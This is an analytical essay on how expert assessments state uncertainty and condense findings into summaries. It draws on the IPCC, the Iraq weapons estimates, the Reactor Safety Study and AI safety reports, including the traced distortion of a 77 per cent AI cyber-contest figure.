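IPCC authors disagree about what their own terms mean. For *Confident, likely, or both?*, Janzwood (2020) interviewed 14 people who had written or supported two of the IPCC's special reports. Most regarded likelihood as the output of a model and confidence as a judgement about whether to believe it. But one thought that "very confident" and "very likely" expressed similar levels of trust in a finding. Another kept wanting to write "likely" to sum up a balance of evidence that nobody had quantified. A third described a team that had reported its glacier projections with "medium confidence" because the models were rather simple, but had not done the same consistently elsewhere. An earlier version of the IPCC's guidance added to the confusion by attaching odds, such as "about 8 out of 10 chance", to levels of confidence.

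Kause and colleagues surveyed IPCC scientists using combinations of terms from the two scales, and counted how many of the scientists' probability ranges fell within the official range.

| Wording | Answers within the IPCC's range |
|---|---|
| Likely, high confidence | 50 per cent |
| Likely, medium confidence | 18 per cent |
| Very unlikely, high confidence | 42 per cent |
| Very unlikely, medium confidence | 20 per cent |

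When the label changed from high to medium confidence, the experts' ranges widened and moved towards 50 per cent. The experts treated weaker evidence as a reason for a less extreme estimate, roughly as the analyst with one source should have done. But the assessment's writers may already have made this adjustment before choosing the likelihood term, in which case readers discount the finding twice.

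According to the National Intelligence University, senior readers of American intelligence assessments complained that they could not follow those containing both a confidence level and a degree of likelihood. In 2013 a senior official told analysts to state the two separately, and two years later the ODNI directive banned them from the same sentence. The confusion continued after the ban, with agencies still issuing new instructions in December 2018, and analysts seemed to choose "moderate" confidence by default.

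It is still a good idea to state confidence in a separate sentence from the estimate, but that sentence should give a reason instead of a label. "We have low confidence in this estimate" could become "This estimate rests on two small trials of models released in 2025, and a larger trial due in March could change it substantially." A researcher can then look up the trials, and a minister can see that it might be worth waiting until March, without either needing to know a confidence scale.

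The reason should also distinguish between experts who are all unsure and experts who disagree. Shaping Tomorrow's World's *Communicating about Uncertainty in Climate Change, Part II* gives the example of a probability "between .1 and .9". Every expert might think the chance could be anywhere in that range, or some might be sure it is 10 per cent and others that it is 90. In the second case, averaging the two estimates gives 50 per cent, which none of the experts believes. More data would help if the experts are all unsure, but if they are divided, it may be more useful to know what they disagree about, such as whether a laboratory result applies outside the laboratory.

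### "Could not rule out"

In May 2025 the AI company Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with extra protection against theft and against misuse for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic wrote that it had not yet determined whether the model needed this protection. Its policy at the time required the protection for any model that reached a defined level of dangerous capability or that the company had not shown to be far enough below that level, so a model could require it without having been found dangerous.

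In a hypothetical trial, 80 novices attempt a difficult but harmless laboratory task. Of the 40 who work without an AI model, 4 succeed, and of the 40 who use one, 7 do. The model seems to raise the success rate by 7.5 percentage points, but with so few people the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about −7.5 to +22.5 points. If the developer regards a rise of 15 points as dangerous, it cannot rule out either a dangerous effect or no effect at all. With the same model and the same success rates but 400 people in each group, the interval would be roughly 3 to 12 points, and the developer could report that the model helps novices but by less than the dangerous amount.

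"Could not rule out" is therefore partly a statement about the test, and how much it should worry a reader depends on how often the test clears harmless models. Suppose one model in ten is dangerous and the test fails to clear 95 per cent of those. If it also fails to clear half of the harmless models, a model it doesn't clear has a 17 per cent chance of being dangerous. If it fails to clear only one harmless model in 20, the chance is 68 per cent, though a developer could write "could not rule out" in both cases.

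By February 2026 the quick tests had become much less informative. Anthropic (2026) described a "zone of ambiguity" in which its models passed most of the easy tests of biological knowledge. It could therefore no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing the tests was not enough to show that the risk was high. It had supported a large laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. Anthropic could apply the safeguards to its own products at a reasonable cost, but found its uncertainty a weak basis for asking the whole industry to act. The cost-loss rule would predict this, since action by a whole industry costs more.

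A researcher who reads the phrase will ask what result would have ruled the danger out, and whether the trial was large enough to produce it. An executive may see the decision as a selling point, a view encouraged by TechRepublic's headline, *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules*, although the article explains that the model had not technically passed the threshold. A company that wants a customer-service agent can't use the finding about weapons to estimate how often the agent will misquote a refund policy. The safeguards may matter more to a company that works with dangerous chemicals, since Anthropic warned that they could occasionally block legitimate questions.

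Members of the public know the phrase "can't rule out" from police officers, who usually suspect foul play when they say they can't rule it out. A forum post, *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, said a TIME article revealed that evaluators had found the model "may be able to assist novices in building bioweapons". This sounds like a discovery about the model, but Anthropic had reported an open question.

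People who work in public health may take the phrase in nearly the opposite sense. The Institute of Medicine's *Environmental Decisions in the Face of Uncertainty* (2013) quotes the International Agency for Research on Cancer, which calls evidence "limited" when a link with cancer is credible but chance, bias or confounding (another factor explaining the link) "could not be ruled out with reasonable confidence". There the phrase is a reason to doubt that a substance is harmful, whereas in Anthropic's case it was a reason to treat a model as if it might be harmful.

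A clearer version would say, "Our tests have not shown that this model gives novices dangerous help, but they were not strong enough to rule it out. We have added safeguards while we find out."

### Does admitting doubt cost trust?

One of the IPCC experts in Kause and colleagues' survey complained that uncertainty statements had undermined the panel's findings with the public and the media, and that people often used them to dismiss its reports entirely. Many authors share this fear, and experiments suggest it is justified for some ways of expressing uncertainty but not others.

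Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues, in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (2020), ran five experiments, one of them on the BBC News website. Readers saw figures on subjects such as immigration and global warming, with or without a statement of uncertainty. They noticed the uncertainty, but it lowered their trust in the numbers and the source only slightly, and mostly when it was expressed in words. A numerical range had little or no negative effect on trust.

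Celia Gaertig and Joseph Simmons found a similar pattern in *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?* (2018). Participants thought less of advisers who said they were "not sure" than of confident ones. They did not think less of advisers for giving a range or a probability, or for saying that one outcome was more likely than another. An adviser can therefore give a range confidently without claiming to know the exact answer.

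Range estimates may even increase trust in scientists. Lauren Howe and colleagues (2019), in *Acknowledging uncertainty impacts public acceptance of climate scientists' predictions*, gave a national sample of Americans a forecast of sea-level rise. People who saw the best and worst cases beside the forecast trusted scientists more than people who saw only the forecast. The gain disappeared when the text added that nobody could measure the full effect because storm surges are unpredictable.

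Much of the uncertainty about AI is hard to express in numbers. Assessors can put a range around a test score, but not around the ways people will misuse a model that doesn't exist yet. Reporting disagreement can also be a problem. Abel Gustafson and Ronald Rice compared experiments in *A review of the effects of uncertainty in public science communication* (2020) and found that error ranges and probabilities tended to have positive effects or none, while disagreement among scientists tended to have negative ones. A panel that reports its disagreements honestly may therefore get a worse response from readers.

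None of these experiments shows that hiding the disagreement would be better. Most record opinions shortly after reading, so they don't measure what happens when a confident claim turns out to be wrong or a journalist discovers the dispute. Most also concern subjects with long-established data. The best an author can do is give the range where there is one and explain what the experts disagree about, rather than reporting only that they disagree.

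### Officials who see the range and ignore it

Readers may trust a range but not use it. In *How do policymakers update their beliefs?* (2023), Eva Vivalt and Aidan Coville asked policymakers and others in international development what effect they expected a programme to have, showed them research results, and asked again. Participants took too little account of how wide the confidence intervals were and adjusted more to good news than to bad.

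Suppose an official expects an AI tool to save each employee two hours a week, with a margin of two hours either way, and a new study reports six. If the study's margin is also two hours, the official should weigh the two figures equally and settle on four. If its margin is four hours, the study should get a quarter of the weight of the original estimate, and the official should settle on 2.8. An official who ignores the study's margin will settle on the same figure in both cases.

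The spread can also matter more than the average. American employers often use a rule of thumb that a hiring process is suspect if one group's selection rate is below 80 per cent of the most successful group's. A tool whose ratio averages 85 per cent will still fall below 80 about 16 per cent of the time if the ratio is normally distributed across uses with a standard deviation of 5 points, and about 31 per cent of the time if the standard deviation is 10 points. Wilson and colleagues, who make this point, reviewed research on the fairness of AI hiring tools and found that 75 per cent of the results came with no estimate of variability, so officials often had no spread to consider.

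This is another reason to say in the summary what a range means in practice, such as "The tool passes on average, but would probably fail in about three uses out of ten."

### Numbers for events without precedent

Experts disagree most about whether to publish a probability at all when the disaster has never happened. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), that forecasters have no sound basis for such figures. Insurers can estimate the chance of a car crash from past crashes, and astronomers can estimate the chance of an asteroid strike from physics, but there is no comparable record or theory for AI destroying humanity. Forecasters must therefore rely on personal judgement, and Narayanan and Kapoor think that expressing it as a number makes it seem more authoritative than it should.

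A good record on other questions doesn't settle which forecaster to believe. If two forecasters judge the same 100 unlikely events, one might give each event a 1 per cent chance and the other 0.1 per cent. If the events are independent and none of them happens, that result is only about two and a half times as probable on the lower estimate as on the higher. This is weak evidence for choosing between the forecasters, even though the tenfold difference in their estimates would matter a great deal to a government deciding how much to spend on prevention.

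Forecasters reply that people who leave out the number are still making a guess. A government that declines to pay for prevention is acting as if the chance of disaster were below its threshold, even if nobody has written that down. A committee that writes "a serious risk" has also made some estimate, but readers can't dispute it because they can't see it.

Both sides have a point, and they disagree less about practice than it seems. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to choose policies that would be worthwhile across a wide range of risk estimates. Requiring companies to report serious incidents is a plausible example, because it would be useful even if catastrophe were very unlikely. The dispute matters most for expensive measures that only a high probability of catastrophe could justify, such as halting development of a technology. Someone who proposes such a measure should give readers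 a probability estimate, and should not expect them to find it convincing if it comes only from a survey of opinions.

A sensible compromise is for assessment writers to give probabilities for questions that events will settle within a few years, and to give them much less often for other questions. If they do report estimates of an unprecedented disaster, they should name the groups that made them, explain their methods, and give each group's figures separately.

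The 2026 *International AI Safety Report* describes different paths that AI might take by 2030, using scenarios from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries. It also includes forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events. AI experts put the chance of very rapid progress at 20 per cent, and superforecasters put it at 8 per cent. Reporting both figures lets readers see a disagreement that the average, 14 per cent, would have hidden. Readers who see several scenarios side by side may assume they are equally likely, so a report should say if they are not.

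The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has a mandate to document disagreements as well as consensus. It does this mainly through a list, on page 45, of areas where it cannot yet reach firm conclusions. It also reports conflicting results in the text. Among American workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI, employment has fallen by roughly 15 per cent relative to others, while Danish data show almost no effect on employment, hours or wages. The panel takes this contrast as evidence that the same technology has different effects under different institutions.

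That may be right, but the two findings may also cover different people. The American figure is for young workers in particular occupations, and the panel doesn't describe the Danish data in the same way. A Danish minister who accepts the panel's explanation might conclude that her country's labour laws protect its workers. If the findings differ because of the workers' ages, she would need to look at young Danes. A minister in a poorer country has even less to go on because, as the panel notes, economic studies of AI concentrate on advanced economies, large firms and formal jobs. In the IPCC's terms, the evidence for her country would be "limited".

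## Writing a summary that says what the full report says

Most readers stop at the summary, so it determines what most people learn from an assessment. A summary can mislead them even when every number in it is correct, if its writers drop a condition, choose a flattering comparison or combine two results that should be kept separate. The usual protection is traceability, which lets readers follow a summary sentence back to the passage and evidence that support it. Climate scientists have the most elaborate system for this, and governments take part in it.

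### Line by line

The IPCC calls the short version of each report a summary for policymakers. Scientists who worked on the chapters write it, and governments comment on the drafts. Delegates from the member governments, now 195, then spend several days going through the text line by line with the authors. A line passes only when nobody objects. The authors can refuse a change that the chapters don't support. Most statements end with the relevant chapter section numbers in curly brackets. Governments accept the chapters as a whole, without line-by-line debate.

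The summary has to be consistent with the chapters, but the IPCC's rules also let authors change a chapter to match a summary that has already been approved. After governments met in Madrid in 1995, authors revised the chapter on the causes of climate change, and in 1996 the physicist Frederick Seitz accused the IPCC in the *Wall Street Journal* of a "major deception". The rules allowed the revision. Still, a reader who finds that a chapter and a summary agree can't tell which one was changed to match the other unless somebody publishes the changes, as the IPCC has done for more recent reports.

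Kari De Pryck's *Intergovernmental Expert Consensus in the Making* (2021) examines how governments approved the IPCC's 2014 synthesis summary. She treats the summary as something that experts and governments produce together, which describes it better than "digest" does. Before the approval session in Copenhagen, the authors had drafted a box of findings relevant to Article 2 of the UN climate convention, which commits governments to preventing "dangerous" interference with the climate. Delegates could not agree on the box and dropped it, so a minister who wanted to know how the evidence bore on that commitment had to piece it together from the rest of the summary.

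In Berlin earlier that year, governments had removed figures that grouped countries by income from the summary on cutting emissions. The full report kept the figures, which showed emissions growing fastest in upper-middle-income countries, a group that included China. The talks that led to the Paris Agreement were already under way. Robert Stavins, a Harvard economist who had helped lead the chapter on international cooperation, complained in an open letter that governments had cut about three quarters of the text on that subject, and he suggested calling the result a summary *by* policymakers.

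Other authors were more sympathetic to the governments. In *Political implications of data presentation* (2014), Navroz Dubash, Marc Fleurbaey and Sivan Kartha pointed out that how scientists group countries has political consequences. The same is true of AI. A chart of harmful incidents by the developer's home country would make a few countries look responsible, while a chart of the same incidents by the victims' country would show a different pattern.

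Approval did not keep vague claims out of the IPCC's 2007 summary on the impacts of climate change. A 2010 review by the InterAcademy Council, a body of national science academies, found that authors had attached "high confidence" to statements so vague that they were difficult to refute. An AI panel could easily do the same. For example, "AI will affect some jobs in many sectors" deserves very high confidence but is too vague to help anyone make a decision. The reviewers also objected to high confidence in claims with little evidence behind them, such as a widely quoted warning that crop yields in parts of Africa could fall by up to 50 per cent by 2020. They recommended that governments send written comments before the meeting, which would leave less to settle there.

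The resulting summaries are hard to read. Barkemeyer and colleagues (2016), in *Linguistic analysis of IPCC summaries for policymakers and associated coverage*, compared summaries published between 1990 and 2014 with newspaper and scientific coverage of them. The summaries stood out for low readability, which stayed roughly constant while coverage in science magazines and quality newspapers became easier to read and more emotive. Because the study used finished summaries, it can't show how much of the difficulty came from the governments rather than the scientists. Readability formulas reward short sentences and short words, so a writer can often improve the score by deleting a condition.

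In return, governments have a stake in the result. A delegation that has agreed to a sentence can't easily call it propaganda the following year, and negotiators can start from the science instead of arguing about it. But at the climate talks in Katowice in December 2018, the United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait refused to "welcome" an IPCC report on 1.5 °C of warming, even though governments had approved its summary two months earlier.

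These fights were part of Yoshua Bengio's case for keeping science and policy apart on the UN AI panel. The panel's scientists kept control of their summary and met a deadline that would have been difficult if 195 governments had edited the text. The *International AI Safety Report* uses an intermediate approach. The nominees who commented on its drafts gave "technical feedback only", and the writing team had full discretion over the content. A government that dislikes a sentence can therefore say that it never agreed to it. That drawback seems acceptable for a subject that changes as fast as AI, provided the scientists check their own summaries as strictly as a hostile delegate would.

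### The Reactor Safety Study

In October 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the Reactor Safety Study, often called WASH-1400. A team under Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had spent about three years estimating the risk of accidents at nuclear power plants. They broke each possible accident into a chain of equipment failures and human errors, estimated the probability of each, and combined the estimates, which nobody had done for a whole reactor on such a scale.

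The executive summary put the chance of a core melting at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. It gave an American's yearly chance of dying as 1 in 4,000 for a car accident and 1 in 5 billion for an accident at any of 100 reactors. Charts beside the text presented 100 reactors as about as likely as meteorites to cause mass death.

Readers could have worked out a less reassuring figure from the same page. If each reactor has a 1 in 20,000 chance of a meltdown each year, 100 reactors have about a 1 in 200 chance of at least one meltdown each year, and a nearly 10 per cent chance over 20 years. The study estimated that most meltdowns would kill few people or none. But a utility, an insurer or a town near a plant would care a great deal about a 10 per cent chance of a meltdown, and the comparison with meteorites diverted attention from it.

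The charts also counted only deaths soon after an accident. For the worst accident the team considered, it estimated about 3,300 early deaths, followed by about 1,500 cancer deaths a year. Over 30 years the cancer deaths would come to 45,000, so a chart of early deaths showed only about 7 per cent of the total. The summary gave the yearly cancer rate in a table, so a careful reader could have worked out the total, but probably few people who saw the meteorite chart did.

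After criticism from scientists and in Congress, the commission asked a group under the physicist Harold Lewis to review the study. The group reported in September 1978 and was fairly positive about the method, which it thought had made the study of reactor safety more rational. It couldn't determine whether the estimated chance of a meltdown was too high or too low, but it was certain that the study understated the margins of error. It criticised the statistics and the peer review, and found the calculations so hard to follow through the report that this had hampered the review itself. It called the executive summary "a poor description of the contents of the report" and said it had lent itself to misuse in debates about reactor risk.

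In January 1979 the commission withdrew any explicit or implicit past endorsement of the summary. It accepted that the summary did not adequately show the full consequences of an accident or stress how uncertain the probabilities were. It also stopped treating the study's overall risk figure as reliable, though it continued to use the study's methods.

About ten weeks later, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down after a valve stuck open and operators misread what was happening. The body of the study had identified small leaks of cooling water and human error as major sources of risk, and Lewis's group had urged the commission to pay them more attention. That finding was probably the most useful part of the report for people who ran reactors, but the summary gave the prominent place to comparisons meant to reassure the public. Checking each sentence against the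 chapters would not have caught this, because the fault was mostly in the choice of what to include.

### What happened to the 77 per cent

In their executive summary, Bengio and colleagues write that "in one competition" an AI agent identified 77 per cent of the vulnerabilities in real software. They were careful to limit the claim to one competition, the AI Cyber Challenge, which was run by DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense. Seven teams reached the final in August 2025. Organisers planted flaws in widely used programs, and each team's system tried to find and repair them without human help. The finalists found 54 of 70 planted flaws, or 77 per cent, according to the trade publication Cybersecurity Dive.

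The 77 per cent was the combined score of all seven systems. Trail of Bits' *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*, the slides from the results ceremony, labels the discovery rates "competition aggregate results". An editor's note to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) also corrects the number of planted flaws from 70 to 63, which raises the combined rate to 86 per cent. No whole number of flaws out of 63 rounds to 77 per cent, since 48 gives 76 and 49 gives 78.

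Figures in *SoK*, an analysis of the contest by Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) based on the teams' code and the organisers' data, show that no single system found all 54 flaws. Only the system built by the security firm Trail of Bits found a certain flaw in a video decoder, so the other six each missed at least one. Trail of Bits scored 52.4 points for discoveries worth at least one point each, so it found at most 52.

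Seven systems together can find far more flaws than any one of them. If each independently found a random quarter of the flaws, together they would find about 87 per cent (1 − 0.75⁷). The real systems overlapped a good deal, and the winner found much more than a quarter, but readers can't tell that from the combined figure alone.

The table traces the claim from DARPA to the *International AI Safety Report* and then to the report's press release, PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026). It then follows the claim into two pieces of commentary, ComplexDiscovery's *2026 AI Safety Report Flags Escalating Threats* and Fattahi's briefing *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

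| Version | Who | Result | Setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| DARPA, corrected | Seven systems together | 54 of 63 planted flaws | One contest |
| Chapter on cyberattacks | One system | 77 per cent of planted flaws | One contest |
| Box at the start of that chapter | One agent | 77 per cent of vulnerabilities in real software, and a place in the top 5 per cent of over 400 teams | One contest |
| Executive summary | One agent | 77 per cent of vulnerabilities in real software | One contest |
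| Press release | One agent | Top 5 per cent of teams | One contest |
| ComplexDiscovery, opening note | "AI systems" | 77 per cent of software vulnerabilities | "Competitive settings" |
| Fattahi, summary | "AI agents" | Top 5 per cent | "Competitions" |

The most damaging loss is in the chapter's own opening box, where the planted flaws become "vulnerabilities in real software". Nobody can know what share of a real program's flaws a tool has found, because the total is unknown. DARPA could calculate a percentage only because its organisers had planted the flaws and counted them. An editor who asked "per cent of what?" would have caught the error. The same question reveals a mistake on DARPA's page, which states that teams patched 68 per cent of the vulnerabilities they identified. They patched 43 of the 54 they found, which is 80 per cent, while 68 per cent is the share of all 63 planted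 flaws.

The box also reports a finish in the top 5 per cent of 400 teams, which seems to come from another source, since only 42 teams entered the DARPA contest. The ranking matches one from a March 2025 hacking contest for AI agents and human teams, which Petrov and Volkov (2025) ran and described in *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation*. The best agent came 20th of 403 registered teams, but only 158 teams solved anything, and it was in the top 13 per cent of those. The organisers had also chosen tasks so that one of their own agents would solve about half. In a larger contest a week later, the agent that had come 20th came 859th of 8,129.

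The press release includes the agent's ranking but omits the 77 per cent, perhaps because someone doubted the figure or just wanted a shorter bullet. The ranking comes from a contest of 20 puzzles, described in the release as "a major cybersecurity competition".

Reporters handled the claim with varying care. Intelligibberish's *700 Million Weekly Users, 30 Countries, and a Warning* (2026) omits "in one competition" from its opening but includes it a paragraph later. The body of the ComplexDiscovery article correctly says that the organisers introduced the flaws, so its author had read beyond the executive summary, but the editor's note above it makes a much broader claim. TechInformed went back to DARPA's figures and called the contest "a controlled setting".

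A traceable sentence would be "In a US government contest in August 2025, seven AI systems together found 54 of 63 flaws that the organisers had planted in real software." It is ten words longer than the executive summary's version and would score worse on a readability formula. It also makes the AI systems look more capable as a group and less capable individually, so not all the errors in the original made AI seem more alarming.

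Researchers would also want the chapter or an annex to say how many flaws could be found without AI. Zhang and colleagues found that an ordinary fuzzer, a program that feeds software huge numbers of altered inputs until something breaks, could find 34 of the 63 planted flaws without any AI. The contest systems found 22 that the fuzzer could not, which is a better measure of what AI added than 54 or 77 per cent.

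### Drafting from a list of findings

The shared list of findings that keeps separate documents consistent can also prevent most of this, if the chapter authors write it before anyone drafts the summary and give each result its own numbered entry. The entries for the two hacking contests might read as follows.

| No. | Finding | Original source | Condition to carry over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | Seven AI systems together found 54 of 63 flaws (August 2025) | DARPA, corrected results | Organisers planted the flaws, and no single system found all 54 |
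| 15 | The best AI agent came 20th of 403 teams (March 2025) | Petrov and Volkov | Only 158 teams solved anything |

The drafter then puts the number of the supporting finding after every factual sentence in the summary. A sentence with no number is either an opinion or a new claim, which needs evidence in a chapter first. A sentence with two numbers combines two results, and the drafter should check that they belong together. The numbers would have made the merger of findings 14 and 15 look suspicious immediately. The published version can keep the numbers as links or as references in brackets, as the IPCC does. In the *International AI Safety Report*, the box on cyberattacks has no citations, although nearly every paragraph of the chapter below it has them.

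A summary can't include every condition, so the drafter keeps the ones that could reverse a reader's decision. Suppose, with invented figures, that a firm's software has 100 flaws, each with a 0.5 per cent chance of causing a £1 million loss. The firm has run one AI scanner and could pay £150,000 for a manual review that would remove the remaining flaws. If it believes the scanner found 77 per cent, it expects to lose £115,000 from the 23 flaws left and skips the review. If a single scanner finds only 40 per cent, the expected loss is £300,000 and the firm should pay for the review. The summary therefore has to say that seven systems together found the 77 per cent. The $85,000 of cloud computing that each team received can be left to the chapter, unless the reader is deciding whether to enter a contest.

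Somebody who did not draft the summary should then trace each sentence past the chapter to the original source. For the 77 per cent figure, the chapter would have shown that the flaws were planted, but only DARPA's page shows that the figure came from seven teams. A three-page summary might contain 60 factual sentences, and at 20 minutes each the check would take 20 hours, which is still little compared with the time spent writing the chapters. If time is short, the checker should start with the numbers and comparisons, since people are most likely to repeat those.

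A different person should then read from the list to the summary and note which findings the summary omits. Most should be omitted, but if the missing ones nearly all point the same way, or include the result that a particular reader most needs, the selection is misleading even if every sentence is accurate. With this check, Rasmussen's team would have had to consider whether leaving out small leaks and operator errors was misleading. The chapter authors are the obvious people to do this check. They should be able to block a sentence that their chapter does not support, as IPCC authors can, but not just because they would have preferred a different emphasis, or the summary will grow to the length of a chapter.

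The numbers also speed up corrections. When DARPA changed its count of planted flaws from 70 to 63, a team could have searched its working drafts for "14" and found every sentence that needed changing.

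## Public and restricted versions of the same assessment

Some assessments have a full version for officials and a shorter one for the public. Readers of the shorter version cannot trace its claims back to the full text, so they have to trust that the two agree. Intelligence agencies do this to protect their sources. AI developers do it because a detailed account of how a model helps with a biological weapon could help someone make one, and because it could show competitors how the model works. According to *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025), several developers already share many details of their tests with selected outside bodies, such as national AI safety institutes.

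Whoever prepares the public version of an assessment has to remove secret information, but they often remove statements of uncertainty too, even when those statements reveal nothing secret.

### The Iraq estimate and its white paper

In October 2002 American intelligence agencies completed a National Intelligence Estimate, the same kind of joint document as the 1951 one on Yugoslavia, about Iraq's weapons programmes. The CIA released an unclassified white paper based on it a week before Congress was due to vote on the use of force, as the Carnegie Endowment (2004) recounts. After the war, when nobody had found the weapons, the staff who prepared the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004) put sentences from the two versions side by side. ("BW" means biological warfare.)

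| Subject | Estimate, for officials | White paper, for the public |
|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | "We judge that Iraq has some lethal and incapacitating BW agents" | "Iraq has some lethal and incapacitating BW agents" |
| Chemical production | "We assess" that Iraq has restarted production of mustard, sarin, cyclosarin and VX | Iraq has restarted production of chemical agents, "probably including" those four |
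| Chemical stockpile | "Little specific information", but probably 100 to 500 metric tons | Probably "a few hundred metric tons" |
| Aluminium tubes | Most agencies think they are for enriching uranium, but the Energy Department thinks they probably are not | "Most intelligence specialists" think they are for enrichment, but "some" disagree |
| Drone | Probably meant to deliver biological weapons, but Air Force intelligence disagrees | "Most analysts" think it is probably meant to deliver biological weapons |

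The white paper still contained some hedges. Its sentence on chemical production dropped "we assess", which had applied to whether Iraq was making any agents, and added "probably", which applied only to which agents it was making. A reader who checked only that each sentence still had a hedge would have missed the change.

The tubes show how much information a reader can lose when a dissenter becomes "some". The estimate's "most agencies" included two that mainly collect intelligence and do not analyse it from all sources. The four that do were evenly split. The CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency thought the tubes were for enrichment, and the Energy and State departments disagreed. Suppose that each agency is right 70 per cent of the time, that their errors are independent, and that a reader starts with even odds. A reader who assumes four agencies against two will put the chance that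 the tubes were for enrichment at about 84 per cent. Counting only the four all-source agencies lowers it to 50 per cent. If the Energy Department, which had the government's nuclear experts, is right 90 per cent of the time on this subject, the chance falls to about 21 per cent. Real agencies share sources, so these figures are only illustrative, but a reader who saw only "most" and "some" could not have made these adjustments.

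After the sentence on biological weapons, the white paper also added that Iraq might use them against "the U.S. Homeland". The estimate did not say this in the same place, and it discussed such attacks only as something Iraq might attempt if its leaders feared that an attack threatening their survival was imminent or unavoidable, or possibly for revenge. A senator could conclude from the estimate that an invasion might provoke an attack on the United States, and from the white paper that the danger of such an attack was a reason to invade. Officials left the section on when Iraq would use its weapons out of the white paper partly because they had low confidence in those judgements, and partly because they did not want to show Saddam Hussein what they thought he was thinking.

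The official in charge gave a mundane explanation for the missing "we judge". When his staff began an early draft in May 2002, nobody knew whose name the paper would carry, so he advised the writer to avoid the first person. He called the suggestion "non-substantive". He also thought the heading "key judgments" made it clear that everything below it was an assessment. That may be true for readers who work with such documents every day. But a 1998 white paper on Iraq used "we" only once and still expressed doubt, with phrases such as "the evidence strongly suggests". The 2002 draft could also have used "analysts judge", which would have worked no matter whose name the paper carried.

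Officials had a security reason for leaving out the names of the dissenting agencies. If Iraq learned that an American agency believed the tubes were for rockets, it could use that as a cover story. But the white paper already stated that some specialists thought the tubes were for conventional weapons, so Iraq could find the cover story there anyway. The omission kept American readers from learning from the paper that the government's own nuclear experts believed the tubes were probably not for a nuclear programme.

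Some of the overconfidence was already in the classified text. One CIA analyst told the committee that the estimate's flat statement that Baghdad had chemical and biological weapons did not reflect the body of the document as accurately as it could have. The agencies wrote the estimate in about three weeks, though such work normally takes months. The committee doubted that more time would have fixed the fundamental errors of analysis. However, it concluded that removing the caveats had misrepresented the agencies' judgements to people who could not see the original, a criticism that would hold even if inspectors had later found the weapons.

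### The British dossier

On 24 September 2002 the British government published a dossier based on the work of its Joint Intelligence Committee (JIC), which assesses intelligence for ministers. In March the JIC had described intelligence on Iraq's weapons as "sporadic and patchy", and in August it had admitted that it knew little about Iraq's chemical and biological work since late 1998. The dossier instead said that intelligence "rarely offers a complete account" of hidden activities and that the need to protect sources limited the detail it could give.

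Both statements are true of intelligence in general, but together they probably misled readers more than saying nothing would have. Lord Butler's committee, which reviewed the intelligence in 2004, thought readers might take the remark about sources to mean that the government had fuller and firmer evidence than it could publish. The prime minister, Tony Blair, strengthened that impression by telling the House of Commons that the intelligence picture was "extensive, detailed and authoritative".

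The JIC had written that chemical and biological munitions "could be with military units and ready for firing within 20–45 minutes". In its most famous sentence, the dossier said the weapons could be deployed within 45 minutes. It did not mention munitions reaching units, so readers had to guess what kind of weapon it meant and how far it could travel. The Arms Control Association reports that Butler's committee thought the claim needed significant clarification. The committee found no evidence of deliberate distortion, but concluded that "more weight was placed on the intelligence than it could bear".

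The British failure had a different cause from the American one. Ministers wanted a document to support their policy, and the JIC agreed to take responsibility for it to keep it accurate. This lent the JIC's authority to an argument. The Iraq Inquiry, the official investigation into Britain's part in the war, later agreed with Butler that it was a mistake not to see the risk of combining assessment with the case for action.

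Sir John Scarlett, who had chaired the JIC in 2002, told the inquiry that since Butler's report the front page of each assessment had included a box on the strengths and weaknesses of the intelligence, according to *Iraq WMD assessments, July to September 2002*, a section of the inquiry's report. The box is harder to overlook when an official condenses that page for the public, though the official can still leave it out.

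### What developers have to publish

Developers of the most advanced AI models now write separate versions partly because laws and codes call for it. In the EU, the main text is the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), which covers general-purpose AI (GPAI). Companies can choose to follow the code as one way to comply with the EU's AI Act, and the European Commission describes this chapter as relevant only to the few that provide the most advanced models. The Commission's powers to enforce the underlying rules were due to start on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

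California's Senate Bill 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It was the first American state law to require standard safety disclosures from developers of frontier models, the most advanced AI models (*New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover*, Cooley, 2026). New York's governor signed the final text of a similar law, the RAISE Act, in March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares both laws with a frontier AI law passed in Illinois.

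The table draws on the code, AGORA's copy of the Californian law, *California SB 53* (2025), and the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. The two state columns list the duties of large developers, which have annual revenue above $500 million.

| | EU code | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | Rules apply, enforcement due since August | In force | In force from January 2027 |
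| Public version | Summarised model report, where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk | Summaries of assessments of catastrophic risk and their results, by the time of release | As in California |
| Permitted cuts | Whatever would weaken safety or security measures, and sensitive commercial information | Whatever is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to obey the law | As in California |
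| Duty to explain cuts | None in the measure on publication | Describe and justify them, as far as secrecy allows | As in California |
| Full information | Detailed descriptions of tests and results, for the EU's AI Office on request | Developer keeps what it redacted for five years | As in California |

The California and New York rules give outside readers more information about redactions than the EU code does, because a developer that removes something must describe what kind of information it was and explain why it was removed. A company that signs the EU code can publish a summary with no sign that anything is missing.

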